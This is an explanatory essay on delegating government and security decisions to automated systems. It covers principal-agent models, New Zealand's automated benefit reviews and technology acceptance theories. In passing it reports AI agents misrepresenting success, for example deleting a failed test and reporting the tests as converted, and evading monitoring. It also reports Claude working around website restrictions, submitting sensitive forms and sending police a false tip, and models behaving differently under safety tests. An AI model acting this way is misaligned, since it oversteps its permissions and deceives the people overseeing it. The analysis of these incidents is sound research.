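# Delegating political and security decisions to automated systems: technology acceptance and the limits of delegation

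## What does a government hand over when it lets a machine decide?

Delegation means giving another the authority to decide or act on one's behalf while remaining answerable for the result. Modern governments depend on it because elected leaders cannot read every benefit claim or watch radar screens themselves. They pass such work to departments, officers and clerks who act in the government's name. Software has helped those people for decades, and in some places it now also makes some decisions, such as renewing or stopping a payment, without anyone reviewing the case first.

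Technology acceptance research, a branch of information systems, examines why people use or tolerate a system. Legal and political theory concerns which powers a government may delegate at all. Braun (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that delegating a decision matters more, socially and ethically, than the ethical problems of the system that receives it, although much public debate is about flaws in the systems themselves, such as bias or error. On that view, it makes sense to ask what the government gave away, and whether it can get it back, before asking how good the machine is.

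### The chain of delegation

Political scientists often describe a democracy as a chain of delegation that runs from voters to a legislature, then to an executive, then to officials. At each link, a principal delegates to an agent, who acts for the principal. An agent can be a person, a body or a machine. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analyses parliamentary government this way using agency theory, which studies what can go wrong when a principal depends on an agent whose work is hard to watch.

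Authority passes down the chain, but the principal at each link keeps some control. Voters authorize a legislature to make law and can vote its members out. The legislature authorizes ministers and their departments to carry out a law, but it can amend or repeal that law, question ministers and, in a parliamentary system, remove the government. Ministers let officials decide individual cases, but can instruct them and, within the law, take the authority back. The law often restricts subdelegation, in which an official passes a delegated power on to someone else, such as a contractor.

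A minister who hands case files to a department no longer has to do the work, but still has to answer for how the department does it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* distinguishes between political accountability, which applies to elected officials, administrative accountability, which applies to civil servants, and legal accountability, which applies when the issue is compliance with rules. A single wrong decision can trigger all three at once.

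An episode in New Zealand in August 2026 shows the chain working imperfectly. A law in force since March required the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once a year whether people on certain benefits still qualified. The Prime Minister and the Social Development Minister assured Parliament that nobody had wrongly lost payments. Days later the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some, according to NEWS WIRE's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026). The government had planned to automate parts of these checks, but the reported cause was that staff could not keep up with the paperwork. Parliament could tell whom to ask without knowing whether a clerk or a program had stopped the money, but getting a correct answer was harder. One would expect this from Strøm's analysis, since he thought parliamentary systems might be good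 at keeping unsuitable agents out of office but were less certain to prevent "moral hazard", the risk that an agent performs badly once in place and out of sight.

A machine usually joins the chain of delegation at the bottom, below the official or in the official's place. The department gives it authority in the practical sense that its output takes effect. Like any principal, the department should keep the duty to answer for what is done and the power to revoke that authority. The power to revoke is easier to lose, because taking work back from software requires somebody who can do it instead. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the view of Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, on always having a person supervise AI tasks: "we just don't have the resources anymore." Rojas still wanted AI agents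 to have minimal privileges and to run without a person only on well-analysed, continuously monitored networks. But a department that lacks the staff to supervise a system probably also lacks the staff to replace it, and would then have little practical ability to use its formal power to switch the system off.

### Duties and prerogatives

How much a government gives away also depends on the kind of power. Some powers are really duties. If a statute says that the state must pay a benefit to anyone who meets certain conditions, an official who finds the conditions met has nothing left to choose, and a machine that does the same job applies a choice the legislature has already made. A prerogative leaves the choice to the holder of an office. The standard examples are pardoning a prisoner, declaring an emergency and ordering a military strike. Nobody is entitled to a pardon, and two presidents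 may decide the same petition differently without either making a mistake. A machine that exercised a prerogative would make that choice in place of the office holder.

Most of what officials do falls somewhere between these poles. New Zealand's welfare law requires the ministry to run yearly reviews but also allows discretionary grants for hardship. The Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, introduced in 2026, lets the ministry accept other medical evidence in place of a certificate for some benefits if it is satisfied that this is appropriate in the circumstances, and no list of conditions fully settles what "appropriate" means.

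Legislatures can make a discretionary power more rule-bound, and automation gives them a reason to. According to the same bill's explanatory note, discretionary powers in the existing act kept the ministry from automating some processes without a change in the law. One provision had let the ministry decide whether to go on paying for a dependent child who had turned 18 but was still at school. The bill replaced that discretion with general rules. The child now drops out of the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms, to the ministry's satisfaction, that the child is still studying and not financially independent. The government described this as writing an existing practice into law, and it also planned to use automated decisions in the process. Parliament has therefore made the choice once, in advance, for all such families.

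Applying a rule exactly as written causes harm when the rule is wrong. Thousands of pensioners and veterans in New Zealand missed out on a heating payment in the winter of 2026, NEWS WIRE reported, because the payment was missing from a list of those exempt from suspension. When the ministry reviewed one of these people for another entitlement, the heating payment could stop too. An official with room for judgement might have noticed that this made no sense, whereas a person or program that strictly followed the rule would repeat the error.

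### Four degrees of handover

"Letting a machine decide" covers several arrangements, and the same two cases can illustrate each of them. In one, a man applies for a disability payment. In the other, a radar detects a fast object that is heading for a city and sending no identification signal.

| What the system does | The welfare claim | The air-defence alert |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | It puts the man's income records and medical certificate on one screen. A caseworker reads them and decides. | It shows the object's speed, course and missing signal. An officer works out what the object is and what to do. |
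| Recommends | It adds a proposal to refuse, because his income seems too high. The claim stays open until the caseworker signs. | It labels the object a hostile missile and proposes an interceptor. Nothing launches until the officer gives the order. |
| Acts unless a person objects | It schedules the refusal for Friday. The caseworker can stop it before then. | It starts a countdown. The officer has twenty seconds to veto the launch. |
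| Acts alone | It refuses the claim and sends the letter. A person looks at the case only if the man asks for a review. | It launches on its own classification. The officer learns of the launch afterwards. |

A system that informs or recommends is decision support, because a person still formally decides. Even so, the government hands over some influence on the outcome to whoever selects the facts on the screen. The bigger change comes when the system acts unless a person objects, because its decision then takes effect if nobody responds. If a caseworker is ill all week, an applicant whose refusal was only recommended is still waiting on Friday, when a scheduled refusal would have been sent.

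An automated decision takes effect without anyone considering the case. A system that acts alone always produces such decisions. A system that waits for objections also produces them when nobody reviews the case before the deadline. The New Zealand Government used a looser definition, a decision with "no substantial human involvement", which leaves open how much attention counts as substantial.

Further down the table, the two cases also differ in how much time the human has and whether a mistake can be reversed. A caseworker who has until Friday can open the file and telephone the applicant, while an officer with twenty seconds can only decide whether to trust the label. The ministry can reverse a wrong refusal and pay the arrears, although the man goes without the money in the meantime. Nobody can reverse the launch if the object was an airliner with a broken transponder. The degree of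 handover alone is therefore a poor measure of risk, since a military targeting system that only makes recommendations may put more at stake than a benefits program that acts on its own.

### From advising to acting

New Zealand is an unusually well-documented case of a government moving to the last row of that table. Parliament passed the modernisation bill in late May 2026. The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, with safeguards. The ministry's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), dated 1 July, describes one such use, in the yearly reviews of the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit. The system identifies people whom the law exempts from review, continues the benefit when a client confirms online that nothing has changed, and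 suspends the payment when a client does not respond by the deadline.

The technology behind this is simple. According to *Modernising our processes* (2026), a guide by the welfare agency Work and Income, the system applies fixed criteria where no discretion is required and doesn't use generative AI, the kind that produces text in chatbots. The agency promises to tell people when it has automated a decision about them, and to have a person carry out every review they request. Evidently, a government can give even a simple rule-based system authority over someone's income.

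Newer systems have more latitude in how they carry out a task. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026 by a working group of officials from several countries, describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act in pursuit of goals. The OECD defines "agentic" AI as generally consisting of several coordinated AI agents that break a task down and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. A person sets the goal and the limits, and the system works out the steps. Such a system could have both the authority of New Zealand's program and the latitude that program lacks. Some governments want agentic systems soon. Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* reported in August 2026 that the United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its federal operations to agentic AI within two years.

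Most governments still do not use AI this way. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found some use of AI in 35 of 36 member countries, but staff used generative AI mostly for drafting, searching and summarising. Only 13 countries used any kind of AI in making policy. The survey leaves out the United States and Germany. It covers 2023 and 2024, before agentic systems arrived, so it gives little indication of how fast government use has changed since.

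### Whose acceptance, and what it proves

Acceptance means using a system, supporting it or putting up with it. Researchers study acceptance in three groups, and a finding about one group may not hold for another.

Leaders who adopt a system look at what it does for the organisation. The Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reported that New Zealand's minister, Louise Upston, expected fewer delays and errors and less unnecessary debt, and that officials who appeared with her before a parliamentary committee called automated benefit decisions a "no-brainer". Officials who use the systems every day disagree about human supervision. At the event where Rojas called it untenable, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping it. Will quotes his comparison with giving a gun to a child, where whoever hands it over remains responsible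 for the consequences.

*A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives*, a statement by the New Zealand disability organisation CCS Disability Action, objects that the ministry itself draws the line between "straightforward" and complex decisions. The standard meant to guard against bias and error is also a ministry document, which can be changed without going through Parliament. Telling people that a machine made a decision about them is little use if they don't have the means to challenge it.

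Accepting a system also involves different acts for each group. A minister can decline to buy it, and a caseworker can often ignore its advice, but a claimant who needs the money has nowhere else to apply. Claimants' continued use of an automated service is therefore weak evidence that they approve of it. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of approval where complaining is difficult, and the OECD found that only 8 of the 36 countries had citizen feedback or complaint mechanisms for government AI.

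Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions. Surveys cannot measure it directly, but they can measure perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that the right exists, which may be mistaken. A tax that people hate is still binding if a body with the right to impose it did so, and a claimant may be pleased with a quick automated grant that the ministry had no power to automate.

Both ideas were present in New Zealand's debate, though nobody separated them. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the government argued from results, saying that decisions would be faster and more consistent and that people could trust the system. Some opponents also argued from results, recalling Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Other objections did not depend on how well the system would work.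 Helen White, a Labour member, complained that the official assessment of the bill had blacked out the section explaining what problem it was meant to solve. Ricardo Menéndez March of the Greens objected that the government was rushing through a "carte blanche" expansion of powers without consultation or scrutiny. A survey showing that claimants were satisfied would support the government's case but would not address either of these two complaints.

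## How does an artificial agent differ from a human official as a delegate?

The agency theory that Strøm applied to parliaments is also called principal-agent theory. Economists developed it to explain why an owner can struggle to get good work out of a manager. The problem arises when the agent has hidden information, about the case or about how hard the agent is working, and also has different aims from the principal. A minister can safely delegate to a caseworker who knows more about an applicant but wants exactly what the minister wants. If their aims differ but the minister can see everything the caseworker sees, the minister can correct the bad decisions.

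Most principals face both conditions. They can monitor the agent through audits, reports and complaints and impose sanctions such as dismissal or a blocked promotion, but this takes money and time. Alternatively, they can look for an agent who already shares their goals. Mansbridge, in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, contrasts a sanctions model of politics with a selection model, in which the two sides share objectives without any threat of punishment and representatives account for themselves mainly by explaining what they did. Political scientists call the preference for like-minded agents the ally principle. Jo (2010) notes in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that the standard models support this principle only if the agents differ only in their aims.

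### A model of when to delegate

Suppose a department has to set a weekly hardship grant, and the right amount depends on facts about the applicant that the department doesn't have. It knows the average of the right amounts and their variance, V, which measures how widely they spread around that average. An official who meets the applicant knows the right amount exactly but always adds a constant bias, b, perhaps out of sympathy. The department's loss is the square of the gap between the amount paid and the right amount, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) also assumes a better-informed agent, a constant bias and quadratic loss.

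If the department decides alone, its best option is to pay everyone the average, and its expected loss is V. If it delegates, every payment is off by b and the loss is b², so it should delegate when b² is smaller than V. With V = 4 and b = 1, the expected loss is 4 if the department decides alone and 1 if it delegates. Delegation remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 2. By delegating, the department accepts a small error in every case to avoid much larger errors in some.

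In this model, the department can also do better with a capable but biased official than with an unbiased but less capable one. Suppose another official has no bias but judges applicants poorly, so that payments miss the right amount with a variance of 2. The department's average loss per decision is then 2 with this official, compared with 1 with the biased expert.

The department doesn't have to hand over every decision. Alonso and Matouschek found that the best arrangements resemble familiar ones, including centralisation, in which the principal keeps the decision, and threshold delegation, in which the agent decides freely up to a limit. The department can easily build such a limit into software, which could approve grants below a certain sum and send larger ones to a person.

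### When nobody knows the bias

A department usually has a rough idea of b for its own officials, because it has their records and its managers can guess at their motives, having similar ones themselves. The classic models go further and assume that the principal knows the bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption unrealistic for AI systems.

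If b is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating is the average value of b², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. With V still at 4 and an average bias of 1, delegating reduces the expected loss only if the variance of b is below 3. A system whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 2 meets this condition, with an expected loss of 2. A system with a 95% chance of no bias and a 5% chance of a bias of 20 also has an average bias of 1, but its expected loss is 20, five times the loss from paying everyone the average. The department could not detect this risk from an estimate of the average bias, however accurate.

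Herrmann and colleagues conclude that an AI system can be worth delegating to without sharing its principal's values perfectly. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more. A principal willing to hand an agent every possible decision would need near-perfect alignment with it, meaning that if they learned exactly what drove the agent's choices, they would agree with its preferences between any two options. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less alignment, and an accurate agent may be worth using for it despite a substantial bias. These results assume that both parties consistently maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that real AI systems often don't, and expect delegation to be a harder problem with them.

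Their framework also includes an agent's "reach", the range of options and problems open to it. A department whose staff could investigate a few hundred suspected overpayments a month might install a system that checks every account every night. The system would produce thousands of decisions about small discrepancies that no official would have pursued. Claimants may notice this change more than any other, but comparing the system's error rate with the caseworkers' on the same files would not reveal it.

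### Six assumptions, applied to a machine

The political scientist Gary Miller listed six core assumptions of the standard theory of delegation in 2005. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that all six apply when a government delegates to AI. They do, but several apply only if read loosely, and these show how a machine differs from an official.

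It is easy to accept that an artificial agent's actions affect the principal's outcomes, since a system that reviews tax returns or flags welfare fraud changes who gets paid. Identifying which action matters is harder. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important judgements often come during design, when somebody chooses what the system should optimise and which data it should use. In his hypothetical city, a management platform sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the platform responds by sending still more police. No single decision is clearly wrong, and an auditor who examined only the daily patrol orders would miss the design choices that produced this cycle.

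Miller also assumes that the principal cannot observe the agent's actions and has to infer them from results. Wuttke and colleagues think AI makes this worse, because even technically trained administrators struggle to interpret most AI systems. But a machine's actions are often easier to observe than an official's, even if the reasons for them are hard to understand. Software can log every step, which no caseworker does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used such logs to study 8,600 real sessions of AI coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% contained a severe evasion of monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the tests as converted. A manager who read only the final summary would have missed the deletion, although it was in the log. Information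 about a machine's work may therefore often be hidden only because nobody has had time to read the log.

Self-interest is the part of the standard theory that fits an artificial agent worst. In that theory, agents shirk, or do less than the job requires, unless the principal makes the effort worth their while. Wuttke and colleagues accept that AI systems have no intentions and substitute technical causes. Skewed training data, errors in the model's specification or a badly defined objective can all push outputs away from what the department wants. This difference matters because sanctions work when an agent anticipates them. An official who may lose a promotion over careless refusals has a reason to be careful, but a machine has no career to lose. The department can switch it off or have it retrained, but neither deters it. Developers use rewards and penalties in training, but these shape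 a system before it has any authority, so they work more like schooling than like the threat of dismissal. A principal who cannot punish an agent has to rely on choosing a good one, as in Mansbridge's selection model.

An artificial agent's aims can diverge from its principal's without self-interest, as a case documented in 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's AI model, Claude, took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, and in others it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes one incident, in which a version of Claude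 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages and sent the police a false tip.

Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. Claude was not working for any of these agencies, so the incidents don't show how often a government's own system would do the same. They do suggest that shirking is the wrong thing to look for. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in some more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, its models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they were given. Unlike an official who shirks, these models carried on with a task when a sensible clerk would have stopped to ask.

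The theory also assumes that both sides know the rules of the game and choose rationally within them, so a principal can predict how the agent will respond. Wuttke and colleagues observe that developers and managers may understand a system's goal without being able to predict its behaviour in new situations. A caseworker who hears that the minister wants shorter waiting times knows that the minister does not want every applicant refused, but a system that maximises the number of closed files may have nothing that prevents it from refusing them all.

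A rational agent can exploit the rules in ways that a simple program can't. In Jo's model of a bureaucracy, a subordinate proposes a policy, and a boss can change it but incurs a loss by doing so. Suppose the boss's ideal policy is 0, the subordinate's is 3, and changing a proposal means a loss of 4 for the boss. The boss's loss from the policy itself is the square of its distance from 0, so the boss will accept any policy within 2 of the ideal. A subordinate who knows this proposes exactly 2, and the boss accepts it. If a program with fixed rules proposed 3, without anticipating the boss's response, the boss would change the policy to 0.

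This manoeuvring is also why the ally principle can fail in Jo's model. A legislature that wants a policy of 0 and cannot replace the subordinate does best to appoint a boss whose ideal is -2. That boss tolerates anything up to 0, so the subordinate proposes 0. If the subordinate were a fixed-rule program that always produced a 3, the same appointment would backfire, because the boss would move the policy to -2. A department that puts a person in charge of checking a machine would therefore need to know whether the machine adjusts its proposals to its boss or follows a fixed rule.

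### The supplier in between

Miller's remaining two assumptions are that a single, unified principal sets the terms, and that this principal has enough bargaining power to make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Wuttke and colleagues find that the policymakers and senior administrators who decide whether and how to use AI roughly fit the description of a unified principal. They are more doubtful about bargaining power, because governments often depend on outside vendors, standardised tools and existing infrastructure.

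A state employs a human official directly, but it gets a commercial AI system from a supplier with its own aims. The supplier decides how to train the model, when to update it and what customers may use it for. An update meant for all customers could change how a ministry's system handles borderline claims without anyone in the ministry choosing this. The ministry can write penalties into the contract, but the supplier pays them, and it cares about the contract as a whole and may not care much about any one claim. Santoro therefore treats procurement as the point at which a government formally delegates its authority into a system's design, and wants suppliers to demonstrate the system's built-in limits before they win the contract.

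The supplier of an AI system can also refuse what a government asks. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) traces how a dispute over guardrails, the limits on what an AI system will do or what customers may do with it, grew into one of the largest confrontations so far between a leading AI company and the US government. A human official can refuse an order too, and sometimes should, but the minister can usually replace that official, whereas a supplier's refusal can cover every copy of the system at once. This could be a dangerous dependence or a useful check on the state, and much depends on what the government was asking for.

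### Competence and control

In 2020, Kenneth Abbott and three co-authors described a competence-control dilemma that affects every kind of delegation. Principals look for competent agents, but an agent that knows far more than its principal is hard to monitor or overrule. If the knowledge gap grows wide enough, the principal can end up following the agent.

In the simple model, this can happen because V, which measures how badly the department would do on its own, can rise above 4. Suppose the department adopts a good system and lets its experienced caseworkers go, which raises V to 9. Then an update raises the system's bias to 2.5, for a loss of 6.25. The department would have rejected such a system when V was 4, but it now keeps it because deciding alone would mean a loss of 9. It has followed the rule at every step and is still worse off than before it delegated.

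Wuttke and colleagues derive three tensions from the dilemma. Assessability is the principal's ability to understand and evaluate how the agent reaches its decisions. Dependency is the loss of the ability to reverse the delegation, as the department gives up the people and knowledge it would need to do the work itself. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. They expect "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use while the loss of control builds up unnoticed. They tested the public's reaction to each tension in a British survey experiment.

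The three do not separate machines from officials equally well. Some machines are far easier to assess than others. Anyone who can read the rules can check New Zealand's fixed-criteria benefit reviews, whereas even the developers of a large neural network may be unable to check how it reaches its decisions. Officials can always be asked for reasons, but the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, says algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people.

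People's ability to contest a decision depends mostly on the procedures around the system. A legislature can give people a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, and it can also leave them without any appeal against a human one. A right to human review doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have the time and independence to disagree with the machine.

Dependency looks like the most distinctive of the three. Departments also rely on their human experts, but experts leave one at a time, can train their successors, and leave behind colleagues who still know how to decide a claim, whereas automation can remove all of these people at once. Dependency is also the easiest of the three to overlook when a department buys a system, because it does harm only if something goes wrong later.

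### A hundred officials or one model

Some of the difference between machines and officials appears only when many of them make decisions at once. Suppose 100 officials each assess claims with an error that averages zero and has a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, one official's generosity tends to cancel another's strictness, and the average of their errors has a variance of only 0.01. Correlated errors cancel less. If every pair of officials' errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average for n officials is r + (1 − r)/n. If all 100 rely on the same model and r is 0.9, the variance is 0.901, about ninety times as much. Adding more officials barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.9.

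When independent errors cancel out, the state's budget and groups of similar claimants benefit, but an individual claimant does not, because the variance of the error in any one case is 1 either way. With independent errors, some offices would undervalue part-time earnings and others would get them right, but if every office uses a model that undervalues them, all part-time workers lose out.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. If each official's error has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the gap between two officials' assessments of the same claim has a variance of 2. They will often disagree, which alerts somebody to a doubtful case. If the errors of two copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the gap is only 0.2, so a second opinion from that model adds very little information. In air defence, an enemy who found a way to make one site misread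 a radar track could probably use it against every site running the same software.

The figure of 0.01 is too low for real officials, whose errors are correlated because they work from the same manuals, attend the same courses and hear the same instructions from the minister. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance of their average error to 0.109, more than ten times the figure for independent errors. The effect of automation on this variance depends on how much more correlated the errors become, which a department could estimate by having several officials and the system assess the same sample of files.

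### Testing, copying and correcting

A machine's errors pile up because they are correlated, but the correlation also makes them easier to remove. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, each error consists of a part common to all the decisions, with a variance of 0.9, and an individual part with a variance of 0.1. If the department finds and corrects the common part, only the individual parts remain, and the variance of the average error drops to 0.001, a tenth of what 100 fully independent officials achieve. The correction can reach every office the same afternoon, whereas retraining 100 people takes months and some of them will go on as before. A department can also copy a system that works in one region to another, which it cannot do with its best caseworker.

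All this depends on finding the error, which is easier with a machine because a department can test it on thousands of past cases before giving it any authority. The department can also run the same file twice, changing only the applicant's surname, whereas a human official would remember the first decision. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one model's conduct to make clearer that the situation was not a simulation, then ran the model again. The model still took offensive actions. Investigators could only ask what a human official would have done under the changed conditions.

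In the earlier example, the system had a 5% chance of a bias of 20. A test that always exposed a bad system would let the department delegate in the 95% of cases where the system is good and decide for itself in the rest, cutting its expected loss from 4 to 0.2. An imperfect test may not help at all. If it misses half of the bad systems, one that passes still has about a 2.6% chance of being bad, and delegating to it carries an expected loss of about 10, compared with 4 if the department decides for itself. The test has to catch just over four in five bad systems before delegating to one that passes is the better choice.

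Current tests of AI agents do not easily support that kind of confidence. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is reassuring, but the test scores still did not measure behaviour in use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it a wrong one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that responds to its guess about the examiner's purpose lacks some of the simplicity that made the fixed-rule program easy for Jo's boss to supervise. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the more general point that a safety claim is only as sound as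 the test behind it, and that good tests are hard to build.

Old files are flawed test material because they include officials' mistakes, and a system that reproduces every past decision has learned those mistakes too. A ministry testing a benefits system can partly correct for this by checking which refusals were overturned on appeal, and it has many files to work with. An air force has few real attacks on its cities against which to test an interception system, so it has to rely mainly on exercises and simulations. This makes it less likely to discover a rare, large bias before the system encounters a real aircraft.

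## What do technology acceptance models predict, and about whom?

Technology acceptance models predict only how strongly a person intends to use a tool and, less reliably, how much that person then uses it. Even a carefully tested system is of no benefit to a department whose staff don't use it, and in the 1980s office software often went unused. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, called resistance by managers and professionals a widespread problem and wanted to predict, soon after people first saw a system, who would go on to use it. Researchers still rely on the resulting models when they ask whether officials, soldiers or citizens "accept" automation.

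### From attitudes to usefulness

Technology acceptance models descend from the theory of reasoned action, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen published in 1975 to explain deliberate behaviour of any kind. According to this theory, people mostly do what they intend to do, and their intentions depend on attitude and the subjective norm. Attitude is a person's positive or negative feelings about doing something. The subjective norm is the person's sense of whether people who matter to them think they should do it. A caseworker may dislike a new program and still intend to use it because her manager expects her to. Ajzen later added perceived behavioural control, which is how easy or difficult the person expects the behaviour to be, and called the new version the theory of planned behaviour.

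Fred Davis narrowed this general theory to computers at work. His technology acceptance model (TAM) replaces broad attitudes with two beliefs about a particular system. Perceived usefulness is the belief that using the system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed six survey items for each belief and tested them in two studies with 152 users of four programs. In the first study, the amount of use people reported correlated 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. Ease of use seemed to affect use largely through usefulness, which makes sense because people get more done with a program that takes less effort.

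In the same year, Davis and two co-authors compared TAM with its parent theory by following 107 students who had access to a word processor for 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variance in the students' intentions to use it. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and subjective norms had no effect. TAM therefore left norms out. But the students had no boss to answer to when choosing whether to use the word processor, so the result is weak evidence about offices where somebody gives orders.

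### UTAUT in two equations

By 2003 researchers could choose among eight competing models with a total of 32 constructs, many of them near-duplicates. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003) merged the eight into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). Respondents to its survey rate each item from 1 to 7.

| Construct | Meaning | Sample item or measure |
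|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy (PE) | The belief that the system will help one do better at work | "Using the system increases my productivity." |
| Effort expectancy (EE) | How easy the system seems to use | "Learning to operate the system is easy for me." |
| Social influence (SI) | The belief that people who matter think one should use it | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system." |
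| Facilitating conditions (FC) | The belief that the equipment, knowledge and help are there | "I have the resources necessary to use the system." |
| Intention | The plan to use the system within a stated number of months | "I intend to use the system…" |
| Use | How long the person actually uses it | Time recorded in the system's logs |

Leaving out the constants and error terms, the model consists of two equations:

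Intention = a·PE + b·EE + c·SI

Use = d·Intention + e·FC

Four moderators, which are features of the person or the setting, change some of these weights. Gender and age affect *a*, which was larger for men and younger workers. Gender, age and experience with the system affect *b*, which was larger for women, older workers and beginners. The weight on social influence, *c*, depends on those three and on voluntariness, or whether the person is free to decline. Social influence mattered mainly where use was compulsory, especially for older women, and its effect faded with experience. Age and experience affect *e*, because practical help made the most difference to older workers who had used the system for a while. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the gender differences to social roles, which may well have changed since 2003.

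For example, a department might offer a 55-year-old caseworker a tool that scores each claim for the risk of overpayment. She expects it to slow her down a little (PE = 3) but finds it easy to operate (EE = 6). Her manager is very keen on it (SI = 7), and nobody answers the helpline (FC = 2). Each score is measured from 4, the neutral answer. The coefficients below are invented but follow the pattern of the 2003 results.

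Intention = 4 + 0.6(PE − 4) + b(EE − 4) + c(SI − 4)

Hours of use a week = 5 + 2(Intention − 4) + e(FC − 4)

In the first weeks, *b* is 0.2 and *e* is 0. If she is free to decline, *c* is also 0, her intention is 3.8 and she uses the tool for 4.6 hours a week. If the department makes the tool compulsory, *c* rises to 0.2, which lifts her intention to 4.4 and her use to 5.8 hours. Three months later she knows the tool well and cares less what her manager thinks of it, so *b* and *c* are both 0, while *e* has grown to 0.5. Her intention falls to 3.4 and her use to 2.8 hours, although she would still give the same four answers. On these numbers, the manager should stop promoting the tool and fix the helpline, which would add two hours a week if it raised FC from 2 to 6.

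Neither equation includes the accuracy of the risk scores. Accuracy affects the prediction only if the caseworker notices it and it changes her view of her own performance. If her office rewards closed files, a tool that flags the wrong people but helps her close files faster could score very well on performance expectancy.

### How much the models explain

Researchers usually judge these models by the share of variance they explain. If a model explains 40% of the variance in intention, the average squared error of its predictions is 40% smaller than if one guessed the average for everybody. Four earlier comparisons found that TAM explained between 33% and 70%. Three of them used students. The fourth, a trial of smart-card payments among merchants, produced the lowest figure.

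Venkatesh and colleagues surveyed 215 employees in four organisations just after training on a new system, then again one month and three months after its introduction. The eight older models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in intention to use the system. UTAUT explained 69%, and 70% among another 133 employees in two other organisations. It also explained 47% to 48% of the variance in use. The UTAUT figures are adjusted for the number of terms in the model.

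Venkatesh and colleagues reached UTAUT's 70% figure, the one people tend to remember, only by pooling all three rounds of answers from the same people and including every combination of the moderators. Without the moderators, the pooled figure falls to between 27% and 30%. With the moderators but only one round at a time, it is between 45% and 48%. Venkatesh and colleagues themselves advise caution about pooling.

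Many later researchers have dropped the moderators, often because they complicate the model. *The Meta-analysis based Modified Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology* (Sadiq, Elias and Mohamed, 2026) reports that in a 2019 meta-analysis by Dwivedi and colleagues of 162 UTAUT studies, the model explained 38% of the variance in intention and 21% of the variance in use. Adding attitude back raised these figures to 45% and 27%. Venkatesh and colleagues had removed attitude because its effect seemed to disappear once usefulness and ease of use were accounted for. The increase suggests that what people expect to get out of a system doesn't fully capture how they feel about using it.

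Intention also predicts behaviour less well than the models imply. Davis and colleagues measured students' intentions after a one-hour introduction and found that they correlated with use 14 weeks later at 0.35, explaining about 12% of the variance. Intentions measured at the end of the 14 weeks correlated with use at 0.63, explaining about 40%. A department deciding whether to buy a system would have only the early measurement.

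Self-reports can hide this gap. In Davis's second study, usefulness correlated at 0.85 with people's predictions of their own use, but somebody who has just called a program useful will probably also predict using it. Szajna's *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996) did better by measuring the actual use of an email system. Venkatesh and colleagues used system logs, and in their first four organisations intention and perceived control together explained between 35% and 39% of the variance in use over the following weeks or months. By the third month, perceived control had an effect of its own, apparently because some people who wanted to use the system lacked the means.

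### Trust, risk and the citizen as user

TAM was not built for citizens at home who give personal data to the state through online tax returns and benefit portals, so researchers added trust to the models. In *The effects of Trust on Behavioral Intention and Use Behavior*, Hooda, Gupta and colleagues pooled the correlations from 90 studies of e-government and fitted a network of cause-and-effect paths to them. Their final model explained 52.3% of the variance in intention to use e-government services and 57.5% of the variance in use.

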